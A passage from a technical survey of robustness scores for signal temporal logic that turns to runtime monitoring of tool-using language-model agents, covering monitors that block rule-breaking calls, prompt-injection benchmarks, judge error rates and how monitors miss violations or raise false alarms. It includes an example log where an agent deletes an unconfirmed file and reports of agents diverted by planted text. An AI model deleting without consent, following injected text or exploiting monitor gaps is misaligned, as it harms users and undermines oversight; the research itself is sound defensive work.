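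Averaged STL, which Akazaki and Hasuo introduced in 2015, gives a single number for how well a run meets a deadline. It averages the best margins reached by that deadline and by each earlier one, counting negative margins as zero, and keeps a separate number for violations. With possible deadlines at 2, 3 and 4 s, the alarm in run A gets (0 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17, and the early recovery gets 0.33. However, a late recovery with a large margin can get the same value as an early one with a small margin.

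### Flat scores

For example, a car with five gears must keep its gear below 6 and its speed below 130. Once the car is in fifth gear, the gear margin is 1. A run that peaks at a speed of 80 and one that peaks at 128 then both score 1, so the score does not guide the search toward higher speeds, which are closer to a failure.

Boolean predicates cause the same difficulty. "The emergency brake is on" has no natural distance to its opposite, so a tool has to assign it a fixed value. Inputs that almost trigger the brake then get the same value as inputs that come nowhere near doing so. Smoothing the minimum and maximum doesn't help, because the predicate's value still doesn't change with the input. The bandit method at least gives that part of the formula a gain of zero and switches to the other part.

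A better repair is to replace the switch with the quantity that triggers it. If a conventional controller brakes when the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds, the engineer can use that time minus 1.5. If a neural controller outputs a number between 0 and 1 and the car brakes above 0.5, the engineer can use the output's distance from 0.5. This helps only if the quantity changes gradually. If a network's output stays at 0.01 and then jumps to 0.99, the score is almost as flat as before.

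### Empty satisfaction

A run with a constant gap of 11 m satisfies the cruise-controller property and scores 1, twice as much as run A. The gap never falls below 10 m, so the recovery rule never applies, and the gap never reaches 12 m either. The run therefore contains no evidence that the controller can recover, but its score suggests that it did better than a run in which the controller recovered twice.

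The verdict is correct, but the satisfaction probability can hide a bad controller. Suppose the gap stays above 10 m in 95 of 100 runs, and the car recovers in time in two of the other five. The estimate is 97%, although the car recovered in time in only 40% of the runs where it had to. The simplest repair is to report how many runs triggered the rule and what share of those satisfied it. If few runs triggered the rule, that share is a rough estimate, and the engineer needs more runs or a scenario that triggers the rule more often.

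In 2017, Dokhanchi and colleagues proposed a falsification search for request-and-response rules that accounts for such empty cases. Zhang and colleagues note that such methods need explicit declarations from the engineer. Their own rule for "or" has a similar effect without these declarations. When the search targets the recovery part, the rule scores that part only at moments when the gap is below 10 m. Run A then gets 0.5, and the run at 11 m gets no useful score.

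### Smooth minimum and maximum

Gradient-based optimisers are fast, but they need a score that changes smoothly with every reading. The standard approach replaces the maximum and minimum of m numbers with log-sum-exp formulas:

$$\widetilde{\max}(a) = \frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_{i=1}^m e^{k a_i}, \qquad \widetilde{\min}(a) = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-k a_i}$$

The smooth maximum is too high, and the smooth minimum too low, by at most ln(m)/k. Both errors approach zero as k grows. For smaller k, several readings influence the result. For φ₁ in run A with k = 1, the reading at 3 s has about 83% of the influence and the one at 2 s about 11%. With k = 10, the reading at 3 s has practically all of it, so masking returns.

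The errors can change the score's sign in either direction. With k = 1, the smooth score of run A is −0.29, although the run satisfies the property. In run B, the "if … then" at 2 s is false and has an exact score of −0.5, but its smooth score is 0.03. Repeating a requirement can also change the score. With k = 1, a predicate p with a margin of 0.5 scores 0.5, but "p and p" scores −0.19. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a smooth score sound if a positive value guarantees satisfaction and reverse-sound if a negative value guarantees violation. The basic smooth score has both properties only as k approaches infinity.

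An engineer can correct for the error by subtracting its upper bound. In the cruise-controller property, each smooth maximum covers at most four numbers, so the smooth score is too high by at most ln(4)/k. With k = 10, run A has a smooth score of 0.499 and the correction is 0.139. The exact score is therefore at least 0.36, which proves that the run satisfies the property and gives a safe distance.

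Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, avoid the correction with a smooth maximum that is never too high:

$$\widetilde{\max}(a) = \frac{\sum_i a_i\,e^{k a_i}}{\sum_i e^{k a_i}}$$

One smooth version of the score replaces the maximum with a weighted average in which larger numbers count more, and the minimum with the log-sum-exp minimum. The temporal formula is first rewritten so that "not" applies only to predicates. The smooth score never exceeds the exact score, so a positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the formula and would still satisfy it after any change smaller than that value. A negative value is inconclusive, as with run A, which scores −0.88 when k = 1. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) gets the same one-sided guarantee for the maximum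 of two numbers by subtracting ln(2)/k from the log-sum-exp maximum.

Smoothing also complicates fast computation. *ScanSTL* (2026), a program that scores runs in parallel, divides a run into blocks and combines their results, which is valid only if the grouping doesn't affect the result. The log-sum-exp maximum meets this condition, so the program can compute smooth "eventually" and "always" this way. For "until", the method also relies on a rule for exchanging minimum and maximum that fails when both are smooth, so the program offers smooth "until" only as a slower reference version. Its smooth functions also have no general numerical guarantee, because extreme predicate values or settings of k can break an assumption they rely on.

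### Averages and means

Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, replace the minimum in "always" with an average. If N readings fall in the time window, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t'} \rho(\varphi,t').$$

"And", "or" and "eventually" keep the usual rules. The score for "until" is the average of the first part's mean score up to the chosen moment and the second part's score at that moment.

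For φ₁, run A's margins average 6.2. For φ₂, its scores at the seven moments are 4, 2, 0.5, 1, 2.5, 3 and 1, which average 2. Run A's score is the smaller average, 2. In run B, the third φ₂ score is −0.5, the fifth is 1.5 and the other five are unchanged, so the average is 1.71. Run B violates the property but still scores well above zero, because the positive scores outweigh the negative one in the average.

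Lindemann and Dimarogonas's score does not by itself guarantee that the planned run satisfies the formula, so they added separate constraints to ensure it. The advantage of their score is that it turns "always" into a simple sum. For linear systems and formulas without "or", planning then becomes a convex quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

Mehdipour and colleagues wanted an average whose sign stays correct. They scale every signal to lie between −1 and 1 and use different rules for success and failure. If η₁, …, η_m are the scores of the parts, an "and" or "always" scores

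$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^m (1+\eta_i)\Big)^{1/m} - 1 \;\text{ if every } \eta_i > 0, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \min(\eta_i,0) \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

The first formula is a geometric mean of 1 + η, and the second averages only the failures, so good parts cannot cancel a bad one. "Or" and "eventually" use the same rules with success and failure swapped. An "eventually" so scored is higher if its condition holds at more moments, which also makes the score more sensitive to time. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the method to continuous time and proves the same link between the score's sign and the verdict.

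The distance guarantee does not hold for this score. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, two parts score 0.2 and 1, and combining them with "and" gives √(1.2 × 2) − 1, or 0.55. Yet a change of slightly more than 0.2 could make the first part fail, and the whole "and" would fail with it. The example contradicts Mehdipour and colleagues' claim that a run tolerates any disturbance up to its score, and Gilpin and colleagues' description of this score as never exceeding the exact one. The score also depends on how the parts are grouped. Three parts with scores 0.2, 0.2 and 1 give 0.55 if the first two are combined first and 0.36 if the last two are.

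The table compares the definitions on the two runs. For the arithmetic–geometric score, the gap ranges from 0 to 100 m, and the table converts the results back to metres:

| Score | Does the sign match the verdict? | Is the size a safe distance? | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes, except at 0 | yes | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 1 | not always | no | −0.29 | −0.67 |
| Gilpin and colleagues, k = 1 | if positive | if positive | −0.88 | −1.40 |
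| Lindemann and Dimarogonas | not always | no | 2 | 1.71 |
| Mehdipour and colleagues | yes, except at 0 | no | 3.6 | −0.14 |

Experiments have not shown which score is best for planning. Mehdipour and colleagues planned a robot's route through two regions and then added random noise to its controls. The plan from their score failed in 41% of simulations on average, compared with 58% for the log-sum-exp plan. Their plan kept the robot in each region for several steps, while the log-sum-exp plan visited the centre of each region for one step.

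Gilpin and colleagues tested the three approaches on another robot task and measured each plan by its standard score. Their own method averaged 0.17, log-sum-exp −0.12 and the arithmetic–geometric score −5.5. The arithmetic–geometric score has no derivative where a part of the formula scores zero, and they suggest that this and many local optima led to its poor result. But they also ran that method in different software with a different optimiser, which may explain some of the gap.

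Paul and colleagues take a more general approach, treating "and" and "or" as two operations in an algebra. Minimum and maximum are one choice for these operations, and ordinary true-or-false logic is another. For their logic of robot teams, they prove that the score agrees with the verdict if the rules for combining values meet certain monotonicity conditions. Designers can therefore check a new rule against those conditions instead of proving the result again. A score can also include both a margin and the set of agents that meet the condition, which distinguishes a drone with two spare neighbours from one with none. But it may be unclear which of two such scores is better, for example if one team has larger margins and the other has more spare neighbours.

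Smooth scores can also be used to train neural controllers directly, since the training program can compute how each network weight affects the score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, use a score that is differentiable almost everywhere and positive only if the run satisfies the formula. They point out that a network trained for a high score may satisfy the formula on its training runs but still violate it from a new starting point. Their controller therefore ends in a layer that adjusts each command to meet constraints derived from the formula, both in training and in use. The method does not cover "until", "or" or nested temporal operators, so it could not handle the cruise controller's recovery rule.

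### A large margin is not a low probability of failure

The safe distance around a run does not measure how likely its readings are to move that far. Suppose two cars have normally distributed scores, both with a mean of 0.5 m. The first car's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so about one run in 3.5 million fails. The second car's have a standard deviation of 1 m, so 31% of its runs fail. If we saw only one run from each car, and both scored 0.5 m, the cars would look equally safe.

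Even with the same noise, equal scores can mean different risks. Suppose the gap must reach 12 m at least once in four readings. In one run, the gap is 12.5 m at one reading and far below 12 m at the other three, while in another it is 12.5 m at all four. Both runs score 0.5 and have the same safe distance. If noise independently pushes each 12.5 m reading below 12 m with probability 0.3, the first run fails 30% of the time. The second fails only if all four readings drop below 12 m, which happens with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

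An averaged score would rank these two runs correctly, but it wouldn't give either percentage. The percentages depend on how large the noise is and whether errors at successive readings are independent, and the trace shows neither. If one slow sensor fault lowered all four readings together, the second run would also fail 30% of the time.

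## What changes when the system is a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a file system or a payment service, and reading what they return. Its trace is a log in which each step is a message from the user, a message from the agent, or a tool call with its arguments and result. The horizon is measured in steps instead of seconds, and the tester caps it. Runs vary because the model normally draws each word from a probability distribution, and because the user (in tests often a second language model) can answer differently each time. An engineer can therefore sample runs, check each one and count how many pass, as with the cruise controller.

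### Two properties and a short log

Suppose the cap is 20 steps, numbered 0 to 19. The first requirement is that the agent deletes no file until the user has confirmed:

$$\psi_1 = G_{[0,19]}\,\lnot\text{delete} \;\lor\; \big(\lnot\text{delete}\;\,U_{[0,19]}\;\text{confirm}\big)$$

The part before "or" is there because the "until" alone would fail an agent that never deletes anything and so never asks. The second requirement is that the agent reports every deletion to the user within two steps:

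$$\psi_2 = G_{[0,19]}\,\big(\text{delete} \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,\text{report}\big)$$

A deletion at step 19 would have until step 21, but under the finite-trace convention, a report that is still due when the session ends counts as missing. Here is a three-valued monitor on a short log:

| Step | Event | ψ₁ | ψ₁ for notes.txt alone | ψ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | User asks for a tidy folder; agent lists it and asks to delete draft.txt | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
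| 3 | User agrees | true | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 4 | Agent deletes draft.txt | true | inconclusive | report due by step 6 |
| 5 | Agent deletes notes.txt | true | false | report due by step 6 |
| 6 | Agent tells the user about both deletions | true | false | inconclusive, nothing due |
| End | | true | false | true |

The agent deleted notes.txt without permission, but ψ₁ is still true because the first confirmation lifts the ban on every later deletion. The engineer meant the rule to apply to each file separately. First-order temporal logic can express this with delete(f) and confirm(f) in place of "delete" and "confirm", and with the requirement that the formula hold for every file f. The log violates this new formula at step 5.

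In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded logs against five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". Some of the logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails or web pages is meant to divert an agent from its task. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules fired on 70.1% of the 1,931 runs in which the attack succeeded, but also on 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs.

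The false alarms came mainly from limits in the logs. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so every payment counts as unapproved. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with more conversation, 52.5% of 1,980 logs contain a permission before the agent changes anything. A rule based on data that was in the logs worked better. When the payment rule fired only for payees that had not appeared in the account's records, alarms on ordinary banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, though detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. None of the three attack benchmarks in the study records clock times, so a rule such as "consent within the last 24 hours" cannot be tested on them.

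### Violation rates with and without a monitor

Several groups have used such rules to stop an agent before it breaks them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a check and a response. Before a household robot pours a liquid, for example, one rule checks whether the target is allowed to get wet and stops the robot if it isn't. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) enforces rules about the sequence of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening that customer's order. A solver tests each tool call against the rules before it runs.

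Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, rewrite finite-trace formulas after each call. Each of their formulas comes with an assumption about the agent's environment, so a run in which another service fails need not count against the agent. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learned a Markov chain from 30 runs of each task and intervened when the predicted probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. The table gives each rate without the monitor first and with it second:

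| Study | Agent and tasks | Violations | Tasks completed | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Household robot, ten types of hazard | 0–79%, depending on type / 0% | 59% / 54% (safe tasks) | about 1 ms per check |
| Wang and Wei, warning the agent | Household robot, GPT-4o-mini | 41% / 14% | 59% / 48% | under 50 ms per decision |
| Wang and Wei, halting the agent | The same | 41% / 3% | 59% / 10% | under 50 ms per decision |
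| Kamath and colleagues | Airline service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% / 0% | 42% / 44% | not given |
| Kamath and colleagues | Airline service, Qwen3-32B | 65% / 0% | 17% / 36% | 147 s on a 333 s task |
| Xiao and colleagues | Customer service in seven fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% / 2% (forbidden tasks) | 91% / 90% (permitted tasks) | 0.14 s on a 2 s task |

The named models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have different rates. The zero rates also need careful interpretation. Kamath and colleagues' program refuses every call that breaks a formula, which guarantees full compliance with the formulas but does not show that the formulas capture the written policy. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote their rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test. When they had OpenAI's o1 write rules instead, one rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

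Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next, so an engineer has to sample runs with the monitor switched on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

A combined violation rate can hide which rule is responsible, so the engineer should estimate each rule's violation rate separately. Xiao and colleagues also scored recorded customer-service runs without intervening. Among the runs in which Claude 3.7 reached the right result, 97–99% broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule included, a combined rate would give almost no information about the others.

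### Predicates that need a judge

Software can determine exactly which tool an agent called, which path it passed, how many calls it has made and whether a refund is at most $42. Xiao and colleagues allow only predicates of this kind, so the same log always gets the same verdict. Predicates about meaning, such as whether a message is deceptive, have to be judged by a classifier or a second language model, which makes mistakes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a monitor called TemporalGuard that turns conversation messages into propositions and then checks temporal formulas over them. The formula check is exact, but the verdict can still be wrong if the propositions misrepresent the messages.

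The log records "confirm" directly if the user presses a button, but if the user types "fine, go ahead", a person or program has to decide what the user agreed to. Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in 483 logs from an attack benchmark called STAC. They found approvals in 6 logs when they searched by tool name, in 39 with a strict search for words that grant permission, and in 70 with a looser search.

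Exact rules detect more unsafe behavior when they closely fit the test. R-Judge is a set of 571 agent records with human safety labels. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules flagged only 24% of its unsafe records, along with 16% of the safe ones, because recognizing most of the unsafe cases requires understanding what a text means. Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from the benchmark's own list of risks. Their rules caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe.

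An exact predicate can sometimes stand in for a judged one. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests whether an agent's answers about program code rest on what it has read, using a predicate that requires every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. The predicate agreed with a language-model judge on 78% of 1,917 runs, but it passed 21% of answers and the judge passed 6%, and two unrelated checks with those pass rates would agree 75% of the time. The predicate also passes every refusal that mentions no names or numbers, which is another case of empty satisfaction.

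Temporal operators can compound a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 1% of honest messages deceptive, and its errors are independent. A monitor for "no message is ever deceptive" will then wrongly report a violation on about 18% of honest runs with 20 messages. For a property like "the agent eventually sends a confirmation", a single message that the judge mistakes for a confirmation is enough to satisfy the formula. The engineer therefore needs the error rates of the whole formula on whole runs, rather than the judge's error rates on single messages.

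### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose one run in 1,000 violates a property, and the monitor flags 90% of violating runs and 1% of the others. In 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 violating runs and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The reported violation rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate. More runs would not correct this error.

Let v be the true violation rate, s the share of violating runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of clean runs that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the reported rate q and the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

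$$q = s\,v + f\,(1-v), \qquad v = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. It requires s and f, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates from a calibration set, a sample of cases with known true labels.

When violations are rare, the monitor's false-positive rate f must be estimated very accurately. If the monitor flagged 0.9% of clean runs instead of 1%, the same overall flag rate of 1.09% would imply a violation rate v of 0.21%. If it flagged 1.1%, the formula would give a negative number. With 1,000 labelled clean runs, the standard error of f is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the violation rate the engineer wants to measure. Reducing the resulting error in v to a tenth of v would take about 1.25 million labelled clean runs.

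*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. Its classifier raised 3 false alarms in 94 labelled cases, so any reported rate below 3.2% becomes zero, even if the true rate is higher. The correction is also unstable when s is close to f, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of transaction agents found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one data set, so no formula could recover the true rate there.

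The labelled runs must also resemble the runs in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing them with the same sampling scheme, because a monitor may err more often on some kinds of cases. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult, so its f depends on the mix of runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only 4 in 1,000 of its alarms would be real.

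When violations are rare, having people read every flagged run is often easier. In the example, they would read 1,089 runs and confirm 90 violations, and dividing by s = 0.9 gives an estimate of 100. This estimate no longer depends on the false-alarm rate, and an error in s has a limited effect, since dividing by 0.8 would give 113. Estimating s remains difficult because it requires a sample of violations that includes those the monitor misses. Planted violations are easier to collect, but the monitor may also detect them more easily than real ones.

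### Scores without a distance

Some predicates over a log still have a natural margin. A $30 refund is $12 below a $42 limit, and a report can arrive one step before its deadline. But the agent either called the delete tool or did not, so that predicate's score doesn't measure how close the agent came to calling it.

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two pieces of text. "Do delete it" and "do not delete it" differ by one word and have opposite meanings, while "go ahead" and "yes, remove the file" share no words and can mean the same. An engineer can use a classifier's margin instead. If the classifier gives a message a 0.3 probability of being deceptive and the threshold is 0.5, the margin is 0.2, and the usual minimum and maximum rules can combine it with other margins. An engineer can also use the log-probability of a forbidden tool call. A value of −3 means the model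 had about a 5% chance of making that call. Kamath and colleagues note, however, that commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities of all possible next words.

Either number can rank runs that all satisfy the property, so it can guide falsification or importance splitting. This ranking does not guarantee that similar runs share a verdict. For the cruise controller, changing every gap by less than the score cannot change the verdict. For a classifier, the guarantee covers only changes in its output. It extends to similar texts only if there is a bound on how far a small edit to the text can move that output. The sign of the score also matches the classifier's verdict, which may be wrong.

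Wang and Wei avoid the problem of units by monitoring the probability of staying safe. In simulated driving, they compared their monitor with REDriver, an earlier one that raises an alarm when an STL robustness score falls below a threshold. In three of seven scenarios, REDriver gave no advance warning at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8. Wang and Wei attribute this to the difficulty of setting one threshold for speeds, distances and Boolean values. Their monitor warned at least 13 seconds ahead in two of those three scenarios. In the third, it warned only 0.01 seconds ahead at probability thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, and about 15 seconds ahead at 0.7. It flagged none of the safe runs at 0.3, 75% of them at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7.

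Such a probability is close to the ideal score for importance splitting, which would rank unfinished runs by how likely they are to fail. However, it is only as accurate as the learned Markov chain, which assumes that the future depends only on which predicates are true now, but a language model's next call can depend on anything in the conversation so far. Wang and Wei's analysis requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task to get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence, but they used 30.

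Elkoussy and Perez define a distance between logs that covers only tool calls and ignores the wording of messages. It is an edit distance, the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one sequence of calls into another. Adding, removing or replacing a call counts as 1, and changing only a call's arguments counts as 0.5. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a quarter of the reward based on the distance from a correct log. Half was based on a compliance score, the weighted share of rules that the run satisfied, and the last quarter on correct answers. On their full benchmark, the average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and the share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. The experiment does not show how much the distance contributed to these gains.

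As a safety margin, this distance would hardly distinguish one compliant run from another, even if one agent was careful and the other was careless but happened to comply. For example, a rule might allow the agent to delete only files the user has confirmed. Any compliant log that contains a deletion is at most 0.5 from a violation, because changing the file name to an unconfirmed one would break the rule. Any log without a deletion is at most 1 away, because adding one unconfirmed deletion would break it.
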